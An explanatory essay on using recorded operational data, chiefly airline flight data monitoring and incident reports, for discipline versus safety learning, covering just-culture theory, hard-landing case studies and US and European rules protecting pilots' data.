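# Using recorded operational data for discipline versus for learning

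## One record, two uses, and the idea of a just culture

Organisations that do dangerous or closely regulated work keep operational records, which are data produced by the work itself, such as flight parameters, driving hours, staff messages and accounts of incidents. An employer, regulator or prosecutor can use such a record to fine, suspend, dismiss, sue or prosecute someone, which is punitive use. A safety department can use the same record to find causes and to change training, procedures or equipment, which is learning use. Punitive use can interfere with learning, because people who expect punishment may change what they record or how they work. Airlines, air traffic control centres, trucking firms, banks and hospitals have all had this problem. Companies that run AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, now face a similar one. An engineer could use the log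 of what an agent did, and of who approved it, to find a fault, and a manager could use it to decide whom to blame. Much of the debate concerns what safety researchers call just culture, in which honest errors go unpunished but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts do not.

### A hard landing at Sydney

On 10 March 2023, a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 with 185 people aboard touched down at Sydney, bounced about three feet and came down again at 2.96 g, nearly three times the force of gravity. The landing caused no injuries or damage, but it exceeded the 2.2 g threshold for a hard landing. In flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded data from ordinary flights, such a landing is called an exceedance because a recorded parameter passed a set limit. Software can detect an exceedance without data on who was flying or why it happened.

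Using recorded data to punish people takes very little work. If a value is over the limit, whoever was at the controls is penalized. Shanghai Airlines did roughly this in the early 2000s, punishing crews and naming them in notices to the fleet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). In *The World Needs to Learn from its Safety Incidents*, Mark Millam (2016) worried about a move by India's aviation regulator to change the rules under which it can fine pilots for operational mistakes.

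Australia's accident investigators, the ATSB, took the opposite view of the Sydney landing in *Changes made to training after Sydney Airport hard landing* (2023). The problem was the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. Boeing's guidance was to start it at about 20 feet. An outside firm that trained pilots for Virgin Australia was teaching them to start higher, and the first officer, who was fairly new to the 737, had flared at 30 feet on every earlier landing. The first officer knew that the airline's manuals required 20 feet but felt more comfortable with 30. That morning they were flying with a check captain, a senior pilot who assesses others, and decided at the last minute to flare at 20 feet. At the unfamiliar height, they flared late and left the thrust on. Afterwards the training firm amended its courseware, and Virgin Australia reviewed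 its hard landings back to 2017, added simulator sessions and tightened its oversight of outside trainers.

A fine would have punished a pilot who was trying to comply, and pilots trained on the courseware would have kept learning the same habit. The better outcome depended on knowing why the height of the flare had changed that day. The flight recorder captured the height, but only the first officer could explain the change, and a first officer who expected a fine would have had good reason to admit a misjudgement and say nothing more.

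### How fear acts on reports and on machines

An automatic record is one that a machine makes without anyone choosing to report, such as the accelerometer trace at Sydney, a truck's log of driving hours, or a bank's email archive. A voluntary report is one that a person chooses to make about an error or event. A rule may require it, but the person still decides whether to write anything and how much to include.

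Automatic records can catch things that nobody would report, such as habits pilots don't know they have. After one incident on landing, British investigators went through the data from 74 earlier flights. The pilot had made four of the landings, and each time had pushed the elevator control fully nose-down just after touchdown. Aviation Today's *Safety Pre-emptive Pattern Analysis* (2003) describes this as an unconscious habit and says there was no sign of it in the training records.

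On 29 September 2017, the captain of an Air India Airbus A319 suspected a hard landing at Chennai. The aircraft had not produced the automatic load report that should follow anything above 2.6 g, and a manual printout gave only 1.59 g. AeroInside's *India A319 at Chennai on Sep 29th 2017, severe hard landing* (2019) reports that the captain mentioned the matter to an engineer but wrote nothing in the log, and the engineer released the aircraft. It made 30 more flights before the airline's routine data analysis found that the true figure was 3.53 g. Airbus found that the loads had exceeded the design limit on both main landing gears. The Indian regulator's findings don't suggest that fear kept the captain from writing an entry, since the low printout was an innocent reason not to. The regulator still called the missing entry an apparent violation, because its guidelines made the pilot's own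 report a trigger for inspection whatever the instruments read. The rule is common. *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, notes that most maintenance manuals let only a pilot's logbook entry define a hard landing.

Fear of punishment stops people from filing voluntary reports. David Marx's primer for hospital executives, *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), cites testimony to the US Congress by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Leape said that 2 to 3 per cent of major errors reached hospital reporting systems, and he blamed a punitive workplace in which staff often report only what they cannot conceal.

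An accelerometer records automatically, without anyone filing a report, but an employee who fears punishment can still switch off the recorder, work where it does not reach, shorten what it captures, explain the reading badly, or game it. In June 1995, an Ansett aircraft crashed near Palmerston North, New Zealand, killing four people. The pilots survived and faced manslaughter charges. In *Just culture*, Sidney Dekker (2008) recounts that investigators gave the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors, that pilots went to court to stop its use and lost, and that pilots soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. Parliament eventually changed the law. Dekker does not say how many pilots disabled their recorders, so his account shows that it happened but not how common it was.

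After a pipeline explosion killed three people in Bellingham, Washington, in 1999, federal prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry alongside the safety investigation. Several of the pipeline company's employees invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and by Dekker's account they refused to answer the safety investigators as well as the police. The investigators therefore could not question some of the people who could have explained whatever the pipeline's instruments had recorded.

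Punitive use can therefore lead to fewer records, distort the records, or change how people do the work itself. Each industry's history can be searched for these effects, and the New Zealand recorders are an example of the first.

The best close study of distortion is Dekker and Laursen's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), which followed an unnamed safety-critical organisation of 1,400 people for two years. At first, operators involved in an incident reported to a line manager, who typically responded with a reminder or retraining. About six months in, the organisation let them bypass the manager and report in confidence to safety staff who were fellow operators. The consensus in the field was that fear of retribution keeps people from reporting, and the researchers wanted to know whether that was the main influence. Under the old system, they found people eager to confess,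 because a quick admission of "human error" ended the manager's questions and kept the matter from going further. "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," one operator told them, adding that the manager had encouraged it. After the change, reports became more numerous and much more detailed. The study covers a single organisation, gives no report counts, and comes from researchers who were close to the new safety staff. Even so, it gives reason not to judge a punitive system by the number of reports it collects.

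Penalising pilots for hard landings may change how they land. ICAO's *Focused Discussion* (2024), a working paper that a regional safety group wrote with Boeing for a meeting of the UN aviation agency, explains that manufacturers introduced g thresholds to help mechanics decide whether they could skip a structural inspection. Airlines then began to penalise pilots using the same thresholds. In a Boeing study of 570,000 flights, 99.97 per cent of landings fell below the inspection threshold and about 170 were above it. A pilot who fears a penalty can keep the g reading down by floating along the runway for a softer touchdown, but a long landing raises the risk of running off the end. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not compare touchdown points between airlines that punish pilots and airlines that do not, so its claim that penalties have already lengthened landings is a judgement.

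Changed behaviour is also what defenders of punishment hope for. It matters whether people change the conduct that creates the danger or only the conduct that affects the recorded figure.

### Where to draw the line

Most later versions of just culture start from an argument by James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argues that a safety system depends on information from the people closest to the hazard, that they will give it only if they trust the organisation, and that this trust depends on how the organisation handles blame. He uses this argument to reject two positions.

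Reason argues against both punishing every failure and granting blanket immunity. His example of the first is Lord Denning's judgment in *Alidair v Taylor* (1978), an English case in which an airline had dismissed a pilot after a damaging landing. Denning held that some jobs require so much skill, and a lapse in them can have such serious consequences, that a single failure justifies dismissal. Reason replies that every pilot and control room operator will fall short at some time, so under this rule all of them should lose their jobs. Blanket immunity would cover even the few unsafe acts that are reckless or malicious. The rest of the workforce would see that as unjust, and the system would lose its credibility.

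To tell the cases apart, Reason borrows a substitution test from Neil Johnston. The test is to imagine someone from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place, and to judge whether they would probably have acted any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, blame has no useful role. Reason would also ask the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

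At Sydney, the replacement might be another newcomer to the 737 who had learned to flare at 30 feet and who, with a check captain aboard, switched to 20 on the approach. That pilot could easily have misjudged it too. But the result depends on who the replacement is. A pilot from a school that taught 20 feet would probably have landed normally, and by that comparison the first officer fails. Reason's decision tree, a flow chart for grading unsafe acts by culpability, includes a further question for people who fail: were there deficiencies in training, selection or experience? At Sydney there were, so the landing counts as a largely blameless "system-induced error". Reason puts the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in the same category. He was hardworking and largely self-taught, and nobody had properly trained or supervised him.

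The tree gives a stranger result for the first officer's earlier landings. On those flights the first officer knowingly departed from a correct and available procedure, and that branch ends at "possible reckless violation". The smooth landings therefore rank as more culpable than the one that hit 2.96 g. Reason meant the tree only for acts that had contributed to an accident or serious incident, and in 1997 few employers could have applied it more widely. Flight data monitoring covers every flight, so managers now have many uneventful departures from the rules to judge, which no voluntary reporting scheme would have revealed.

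Reason estimates that 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. In the foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and unions, he again puts the culpable share at about 10 per cent. He presents both figures as general experience rather than a count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) extends the same presumption of good faith to the people who operate AI systems.

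Marx, an aircraft engineer who became a lawyer, reports that one American airline found a knowing violation of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and that at least one airline found the same for pilot errors. Both figures are well above Reason's 10 per cent, although the samples differ. If such an airline disciplines people for knowingly breaking a rule, about half of those who come forward are exposed to discipline. If it disciplines them only for recklessness, very few are. Staff deciding whether to report will care more about that difference than about any general promise of fairness.

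Marx therefore asks whether a disciplinary system should react to outcomes, rules or risks. A Texas hospital used to score nurses' medication errors, adding 5 points if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died, and it could dismiss a nurse who scored above 55. A careful nurse could lose the job over a single fatal slip, while an intoxicated nurse whose error happened to do no harm could keep it. A fine that depends on the g reading also reacts to the outcome.

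Marx thinks discipline based on rules is more rational, and some regulators use it. The US Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for pilots who report their own violations only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". But such rules can discourage people from reporting honestly. Marx imagines a hospital worker drawing blood before dawn who turns the lights off quickly to placate an annoyed patient, labels the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside, and mislabels one. If a knowing violation means discipline, she will report that she followed procedure perfectly and has no idea how the mix-up occurred, and the hospital won't learn why people skip the bedside step.

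Discipline by risk depends on what the person knew. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and Marx would punish it. Negligence is failure to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and in 2001 he presented it as the hard case. By 2007, when a US government patient-safety site interviewed him for PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he had settled on three classes. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person has rationalised away. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, such as driving drunk. He would respond to error by fixing the system, to at-risk behaviour mainly by coaching, and to recklessness by punishment, whether or not anyone came to harm.

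The three answers lead to different responses to the Sydney landing. An airline that disciplines by outcome punishes the first officer for the 2.96 g. An airline that disciplines by rule does not punish them for that flight, because they were following the manual, but does punish them for the uneventful flights before it. Marx's own scheme classes the late flare as human error and the 30-foot habit as at-risk behaviour, so the first officer needs practice at 20 feet and the training firm needs a new syllabus, which is close to what happened.

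### Who draws it

Dekker, then at Lund University's aviation school, objects to the search for a line. He argues that culpability is a judgement somebody makes afterwards, in a particular vocabulary and with particular interests, rather than a property of the act itself. Each question in Reason's tree raises another, such as who decides what a person intended, and with what expertise. People routinely adapt written procedures to get work done, so calling an adaptation a violation already takes the side of the rule. The same conduct can also be seen as a deficiency or as standard practice, depending on the point of view.

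The Sydney landing is an almost exact example of his last point. The training firm considered a 30-foot flare correct technique, but the airline considered it a fault, so the first officer became deficient just by moving from one to the other.

Dekker's larger example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after operations and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. One could equally describe the deaths as the result of a failure to help foreign doctors settle into local practice, a lack of regular skill checks like those pilots undergo, or a hospital giving a surgeon medical students as assistants. Each description suggests a different remedy, but calling the deaths a crime leads to punishment and tends to rule out the other remedies.

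For Dekker, then, it matters who has the power to choose the description. He finds a weakness in each candidate. Courts lack knowledge of the work, and their involvement frightens people into silence. A prosecutor inside the regulator understands the work, but the regulator may have helped cause the event and may prefer to see an individual blamed. Professional boards exist to protect the profession's standing and may sacrifice a member to do so. Inside an organisation, he would give the first response to a separate safety department instead of the person's own manager, and bring in peers.

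His worry about judges with a stake in the outcome also applies to the Sydney landing. Virgin Australia had hired the training firm, so a manager at the airline who ruled the landing a simple pilot error would also have cleared the airline's choice of supplier. There is no sign that anyone tried to do this, and the investigation came from outside the airline.

Dekker's argument is better as a warning than as a method. He grants that people can and must make these judgements, but whoever he puts in charge will still need some idea of what to look for, and so will need something like the substitution test. Reason had already left a grey area to be decided case by case, and proposed a "jury" of peers to help. Their main disagreement is that Reason thinks an agreed set of principles reassures staff, while Dekker thinks doubt about who will judge outweighs any principle, however clear. European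 aviation law has since adopted a definition of just culture much like Reason's, but that leaves open Dekker's question of who should judge.

### The case for accountability

The argument from deterrence deserves more credit than just-culture writers usually give it. Dekker maintains that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors, not from making them. That is persuasive for slips, which nobody chooses, but many accidents begin with a choice, such as skipping a check or flying tired. Marx quotes the commentary to the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which argues that people have an added motive to take care before they act if they know that even careless conduct may be punished. An editor of *Aviation Week* made the same case about the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people after maintenance workers failed to cap oxygen generators that then went into the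 hold. He wrote that prosecutors were right to bring charges because workers need some fear of the consequences of doing the job badly.

The check captain's presence at Sydney was a small test of deterrence. The first officer complied with the manual at once, but did so on a real approach and without practice, which most likely produced the hard landing. Critics of punishment can cite this result. Its defenders can answer that assessment was too rare, and that if someone had checked flare heights on every flight and insisted on 20 feet, the first officer would have dropped the 30-foot habit months earlier. Both are right about the facts, but the defenders' version needs only consistent supervision, possibly with no penalty at all.

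Marx also thinks consistency matters. Hospital staff know that clean hands save patients, yet he puts compliance with hand hygiene at about 50 or 60 per cent. He says that if a hospital makes a safety step compulsory but ignores those who skip it, employees will gradually return to their old habits because they will see that the rule is not enforced.

A patient's family or a harmed passenger may also want to know what happened and who will answer for it. Dekker himself warns that stronger protection for those who report can keep information from patients and families who have every right to it and no wish for revenge. Marx would separate compensation from punishment, as New Zealand does with a public scheme that pays injured patients while the criminal law deals with reckless doctors. But compensation alone does not give a family an explanation, and a confidential reporting system may make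 one harder to get.

Immunity can also protect people who should not be doing the job. Reason observes that front-line staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and that seeing them get away with it daily damages morale and makes the disciplinary system look foolish. Colleagues are often the people these rule-breakers most endanger. He concludes that "severe sanctions for the few can protect the innocence of the many." Millam, who opposes fines for honest mistakes, likewise expects consequences for anyone who knowingly disregards safety controls, even if no incident follows.

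Reason, summarising the psychology of punishment, also writes that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and causes resentment, both in those punished and in those who fear they may be next. This applies particularly to recorded data, because penalties based on flight data are nearly always delayed. At Chennai, the analysis came several days and 30 flights after the landing.

### What evidence would decide

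Part of this dispute is about values, such as what an injured family is owed, which data can't settle. The rest is an empirical question of how much the threat of punishment increases care and how much it reduces the information available.

Report counts are the most common evidence that a just culture works, but also the weakest. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone for an incident they reported, and reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The number rated high or severe risk fell by two-thirds from early 1993 to early 1995. Reason takes these figures as a sign that the approach works, and he may be right. But reports could also have increased because more crews heard of the scheme or because they made more errors, and the airline did the risk ratings itself.

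An automatic record offers a way round this because it counts events whether or not anyone reports them. By comparing it with crew reports, an analyst can work out what share of recorded exceedances crews also reported, and whether that share changes when the penalties do. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite compare the two kinds of data like this in *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots’ reporting rate*. The automatic record should also show gaming. If an airline starts fining pilots for hard landings and its g readings fall while touchdown points stay where they were, deterrence has worked. But if the touchdown points also move further down the runway, pilots are avoiding hard landings by landing long, which raises the risk of an overrun.

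Accident rates would be the most convincing measure, but they are the hardest to use. A Swedish study cited by Reason found that an incident-reporting scheme led to more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in accidents. After staff learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents were just as frequent. In an industry as safe as aviation, serious accidents are too rare to show the effect of a change in how one company disciplines staff.

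The last difficulty is that organisations seldom change one thing at a time. The operators whom Dekker and Laursen interviewed said their main reason for reporting more was that they could now make a difference, and that losing their fear of reprisal was secondary. Their organisation had changed who received reports, how confidential they were and how it responded to them all at once, so nobody can say how much the removal of punishment contributed. Better evidence would come from a place where the threat of punishment rose or fell sharply while the equipment, staff and forms stayed the same.

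## Airline flight data in the United States and Europe: limits on punishment by contract and law

Before routine flight data monitoring began in the United States and Europe, airlines and pilots had mostly settled whether the data could be used to punish pilots. A signed agreement with the pilots limits what the airline may do with the data. The law adds a second limit, which in Europe applies to the airline itself and in the United States mainly to the regulator.

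### From the recorder to a closed file

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) drafted the *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023) for its member unions to sign with airlines. Because pilots wrote the template, a negotiated agreement may be more favorable to managers.

A descent rate above 1,000 feet a minute as an airliner passes 500 feet on its approach is a sign that the approach is unstable. Sensors send the descent rate and hundreds of other values to a unit that feeds both the crash-protected "black box" and a quick access recorder, which has a removable disk or card. When American airlines were starting their flight data programs, mechanics collected the disks every 3 to 20 days, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Many aircraft now send the data by wireless link.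 At this stage the file still identifies the flight, and mechanics or outside contractors may handle it, so *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), a guide by an industry group called the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, tells airlines to set rules for protecting the raw data too.

Software on the ground compares the flight with a list of 40 to 80 defined events, flags the steep descent as an exceedance, and moves the flight number and the day of the month into a separate, controlled file. An analyst then checks whether the event is valid. GAO describes a landing that the software correctly flagged for heavy rudder use, but the analyst found that a crosswind justified it and deleted the event.

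A valid event goes to a group that ideally meets monthly. Its members, including the data manager and an analyst, come from the safety, training and flight operations departments and the pilots' union. All of them can study the event, but only the union's representative, known as the gatekeeper, may link it to a particular flight or crew. At a small airline, one person may hold several of these posts, but a manager who oversees pilots may never be the gatekeeper.

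Most events close without anyone contacting the crew. When an event needs follow-up, the data manager, the fleet's data representative and the gatekeeper agree on what to do. *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of an airline that counts every roll beyond 45 degrees to follow the trend, but may ask the gatekeeper to call the crew about one that reaches 60 degrees. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants the group to track how many calls it makes, because calls lose their value if pilots receive too many.

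The gatekeeper calls and interviews the pilots to learn the cause, which for a steep descent could be a late clearance by air traffic control, a tailwind or poor planning. The gatekeeper then writes a report for the group and the crew. Pilots may decline the interview, and the airline may not punish them for declining, so the group sometimes never learns the cause. IFALPA doesn't explain why pilots may decline, but a pilot forced to attend might still not answer candidly.

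Some events are serious enough that the crew should have reported them. If nobody did, the gatekeeper may ask for a late report, which counts as filed on time. The group may also ask a pilot to take extra training. The training must not be a test, it remains confidential, and the airline may not use it as discipline.

The group can identify a crew to management only if every member agrees that the event requires it. Union representatives sit in the group, so each of them has a veto, although IFALPA expects the union normally to agree in the interest of safety. The gatekeeper then tells the pilots and advises them that a representative can accompany them to any interview. The draft does not cover what managers may do next. It also has no list of offences, such as wilful violations, that would automatically end a pilot's protection, though an airline's negotiators would probably want one.

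When the matter closes, the database may keep a record of the interview and training without names. Nothing goes on the pilot's personal file. The airline may keep identifiable data only for the legal minimum period, or for a period agreed with the union if the law sets none. A manager considering the pilot for promotion two years later will therefore find no record linking the pilot to the descent. Anonymity could also hide a pilot who makes the same steep approach every month. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum suggests giving each pilot a code number, so that an analyst can see a repeated pattern before anyone learns who the pilot is.

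Either side can revoke the agreement after proven non-compliance, misuse of data or a breach of confidentiality, and the people responsible "shall be held accountable". The draft's terms are therefore stricter for someone who leaks a pilot's data than for the pilot who flew the approach.

### How American law came to limit the regulator

A contract between an airline and a union does not bind the government. In 1997 about 33 foreign airlines were monitoring flight data, but only four US airlines were: United, US Airways, Continental and Alaska. GAO interviewed the ten largest US passenger airlines and the four unions that represented their pilots, and all agreed that the country first had to settle how to protect the data. They feared that the FAA or an employer would use it for punishment, that journalists would obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, and that lawyers would demand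 it after a crash.

In February 1995 the head of the FAA promised in a letter to take no enforcement action based on information from Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the American name for flight data monitoring. Airlines and unions wanted a regulation instead, because a later administrator could not withdraw it as easily. The FAA's lawyers thought a promise without exceptions would be unlawful, because the agency had a duty to act if the data showed that an aircraft was unsafe or a pilot unqualified. The unions pointed out that the FAA already had a rule, with no exceptions, against using cockpit voice recordings to penalise anyone.

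In April 2000, Congress ordered the FAA to propose a rule protecting airlines and their employees from enforcement over violations found through voluntary programmes, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA's proposal that July, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), was narrower. It barred "punitive" enforcement, defined as a fine or a suspension for a fixed period, but allowed "remedial" enforcement, which meant everything else, including grounding an aircraft and revoking a pilot's licence or suspending it indefinitely.

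The FAA's distinction had a logic, since a fine punishes a past act, while removing an unqualified pilot is meant to prevent a future accident. It was less reassuring to pilots, because the agency was giving up 30-day suspensions but could still end a pilot's career. The FAA called remedial use a remote possibility and said that nothing in its FOQA trial with four major airlines would have led to it.

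During consultations between agencies, officials from other parts of the government raised the opposite concern, that limiting enforcement could make it a weaker deterrent. They thought the threat of enforcement encouraged airlines to find and fix their own violations. In response, the FAA asked the public whether it should also keep the power to bring punitive cases.

Airlines and pilots' associations replied jointly that the remedial clause "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness of any FOQA program", and said they would not continue with FOQA unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. Both had an interest in making this threat, and nobody tested it. The number of US airlines with programmes had grown from four in 1997 to twelve in 2001 with the letter as their only protection, although they had joined expecting a rule. The FAA was in a weak position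 to refuse, since FOQA was voluntary and the agency had no other source for the same information.

The FAA gave up the distinction between punitive and remedial action in its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Under section 13.401 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency will not use FOQA data in any enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

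To qualify for the rule's protection, an airline needs FAA approval for a plan that describes what data it will collect and how it will correct the problems it finds. It must tell the agency about each correction and supply aggregate data, such as the average maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet for each aircraft type at each airport. Data from individual flights stays with the airline. An airline may run a programme without approval, but the rule does not protect it.

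The FAA can withdraw approval if an airline fails to correct a hazard that the data reveals, continues a pattern of violations after a warning, or commits wilful misconduct. Withdrawal removes protection only from data the airline collects afterwards. This gives the agency some leverage over an airline that collects evidence of a hazard and does nothing about it, without making an individual steep approach grounds for prosecution.

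The FAA also kept its right to act on evidence from other sources. If an airline's aggregate data shows steep descents at one airport, the agency can send inspectors there and penalise the violations they observe, and it told the industry that it expected to do so. FOQA data can therefore guide enforcement even though it cannot serve as evidence. This partly addresses the worry about deterrence, but an airline might reasonably see it as a loophole.

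The exception for deliberate acts could be broader, because the rule defines three terms but not "deliberate". A strict official could call the Sydney first officer's earlier 30-foot flares deliberate. In an approved American programme the question would seldom arise, because the FAA would see a fleet average rather than one pilot's habit. This use of fleet averages probably protects pilots from the regulator more than the wording of the exception does.

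### Employers, courts and the public

The 2001 rule restrains only the FAA. When the FAA proposed it, the agency said it had no power to resolve the issues of discipline by airlines and lawsuits by passengers. Pilots' protection from their employer comes from their union's agreement with the airline. GAO found that these agreements generally barred the company from using flight data for discipline or as evidence in any proceeding, and required it to remove identifying details, usually within seven days. Three of the four American airlines destroyed the detailed data within 30 days. Because this protection depends on the contract, a union can lose it in a later negotiation.

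Courts have more freedom. The FAA stated that its proposal would not prevent a judge from ordering an airline to release FOQA data, or prosecutors from using the data in a criminal case. The final text addresses neither possibility. As of 1997, GAO knew of no lawsuit in which anyone had asked for flight data, but it described two cases about similar safety records. The judges in those cases disagreed about what effect disclosure would have.

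After a USAir crash at Charlotte in 1994, passengers' lawyers asked for the airline's internal safety documents. The judge ordered the airline to hand them over but barred the lawyers from using them outside the lawsuit. The judge reasoned that airlines compete on safety and are tightly regulated, so they would keep auditing themselves even if a few lawyers read the results.

After an American Airlines aircraft crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, the plaintiffs sought reports that pilots had filed voluntarily. The judge in Florida found a "genuine risk of meaningful and irreparable chill" and protected the reports because the plaintiffs had not shown real need and hardship. The two rulings are easier to reconcile given the different incentives to cooperate. A company has commercial reasons to keep auditing itself, but an individual pilot gains little from writing a report that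 may later appear in court.

Congress passed a law in 1996 that let the FAA keep voluntarily submitted safety information confidential, including from journalists. The agency did not apply it to Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) data until April 2003. Until then, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), airlines with approved programmes had not let even aggregate data leave their premises, despite the promise of no enforcement. The FAA may still publish summaries that name no airline or pilot, and may release FOQA information to support a case about criminal or deliberate acts.

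Congress has since written a ban on disclosure into section 44735 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. In May 2024 it extended the ban to material that airlines submit in connection with safety management systems, their formal processes for managing risk, even when a regulation requires those systems. It also applied the ban to other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA, but did not change accident investigators' powers. One drawback is that passengers cannot use the data to compare one airline's approaches with another's.

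### Compulsory monitoring in Europe

When American airlines were starting FOQA programs, the manager of the FAA's trial argued against making them compulsory. He thought a mandate would stifle innovation, meet heavy resistance from airlines and pilots, and probably produce minimal compliance. EU regulation, by contrast, requires commercial airlines based in a member state of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, to monitor flight data on every aeroplane with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kilograms, including every Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. It also requires the monitoring system to be "non-punitive" and to protect the sources of the data.

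In Europe, the duty is a condition of holding an operating certificate, so it binds the airline directly. An American airline that disciplined a pilot on the basis of flight data would be breaking a contract, which the union would have to enforce. A European airline that did so might also have to answer to its regulator.

EASA's guidance calls for a document signed by the airline's management and representatives of its pilots. The document should specify who may see the data, how long the airline keeps it, who contacts crews and when a pilot needs training. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, which explains the guidance point by point, suggests removing identities after six months and keeping the rest of the data for five years. Five years is much longer than the early American programmes kept their detailed data, and it allows an airline to study slower trends.

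"Non-punitive" treatment has limits here too. The signed document must state when a pilot can lose confidentiality, either for gross negligence or for a "significant continuing safety concern". The second ground need not involve misconduct. If a pilot has trouble with landings and does not improve after confidential training, the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum would have the training records passed to the head of crew training. The forum expects recklessness and gross negligence to be very rare, but accepts that they may justify discipline and that flight data may be part of the evidence.

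This is close to the just culture that Reason proposed, but it also requires managers and pilots to agree on the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct before anyone knows which pilot will cross it. They may still disagree about a particular case, and the European guidance does not require the unanimous vote that IFALPA asks for.

Because monitoring is compulsory in Europe, pilots there cannot stop it by refusing to sign an agreement, as American unions could. But they can decline to explain what they did, or explain it badly, so airlines still need their trust.

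*Breaking the Silos* (2024), a later guide from the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, describes a drawback of confidentiality. Crews are more honest with a colleague who will keep their names secret, but a safety manager who cannot link their account to the flight data has a weaker case to put to the people who control budgets and procedures. A more open programme may therefore achieve greater safety gains even if crews disclose less. The forum advises airlines to look for a balance but does not measure where it lies.

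European privacy law adds another limit. Raw flight data can count as personal data because an airline can link it to a crew. An employee's consent may not be "freely given", since refusing an employer is hard. An airline can rely on its legal duty to monitor for safety, but it needs a separate justification to use the same recordings to save fuel. These limits don't stop official accident investigators, who have a right to the data whatever the airline has promised. EASA was still finalising changes to its flight data guidance when the forum revised its own guide in December 2024.

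### Reporting programmes that lapsed, and a hearing in Congress

American airlines pair flight data with the Aviation Safety Action Program, or ASAP, in which employees voluntarily report errors and possible violations. The programme grew out of trials in the early 1990s, including one at USAir that asked crews to report flying at the wrong altitude. Under the 1997 terms, as GAO describes them, the FAA acts on a reported violation only if it has enough evidence apart from the report, and then it normally takes an administrative measure instead of imposing a penalty. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct, crimes, substantial disregard for safety or a lack of qualifications.

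These terms restrained the FAA, but employers and unions had to negotiate their own, and several failed to. The pilots' programme at Delta lapsed in 2006, and by early 2009 so had those at Comair, American and US Airways. The disputes were largely about when a company could discipline a pilot who had filed a report. The FAA's promise had not changed, so it was clearly not enough to keep a programme going at these airlines. American later restored its programme.

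When a programme lapsed, pilots lost the reporting channel along with the protection, so a fall in reports would be weak evidence of how punishment affects reporting. Pilots could also still report to NASA, which runs a separate scheme under which the FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations. The lapses do show that unions were willing to give up a safety programme over discipline, which makes their threat to leave FOQA in 2000 more believable.

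In April 2008, the House transportation committee, chaired by James Oberstar, took up the opposite complaint, that the FAA had become too lenient. It held a hearing on abuses of the agency's "partnership programs". The main case concerned Southwest Airlines, which had told the FAA in March 2007 that it had missed compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the aircraft for several days before inspecting them. Two FAA inspectors, who had objected, testified against their office's handling of the disclosure. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

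Southwest had used a scheme for airlines that report their own violations, not FOQA or ASAP. According to GAO's summary, the scheme spared an airline a fine only if it acted immediately to end the violation. Southwest had not done so, and the official who should have insisted on it chose not to. The written rule was sound, but it failed because the regulator's local office was too close to the company.

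FOQA has a similar weakness. The FAA depends on airlines to tell it what they have corrected, and its officials must decide when a failure to correct a problem is serious enough to withdraw approval. An official who values good relations with an airline may never decide that it is. The main check is inspectors who visit airports and watch operations, which is a good reason for the FAA to have kept its power to penalise what they find.

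### Pilots who check their own scores

Airlines have recently begun to give pilots direct access to data from their own flights. Software lets a crew replay an approach or see how often they have exceeded a limit in the past month. Pilots' unions are wary, even though no manager needs to be involved and no one faces a penalty.

IFALPA worries in *Pilot Self-Assessment Systems* (2023) that pilots will compete over who lands most smoothly or burns the least fuel. A pilot who practises for a softer touchdown may learn to land long or with too much thrust. Boeing had the same worry about airlines that penalise hard landings, but with these systems the pressure would come from a score alone. IFALPA also reports that people have shared snapshots of the data in ways that could identify the pilots, and says there is little evidence that the systems improve safety. It does not report how often pilots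 have changed their flying.

In January 2025 IFALPA (2025) added terms for these systems to its model agreement. An airline may introduce one only if it already has a flight data agreement with its pilots, and may never use it for discipline. IFALPA says this is partly to protect pilots and partly because nobody routinely checks this data for faulty readings. The software may show a flight only if every pilot on it has consented, and pilots may opt out without consequences. The software must also exclude events that the monitoring group is handling, and may not compare a pilot with the fleet's average.

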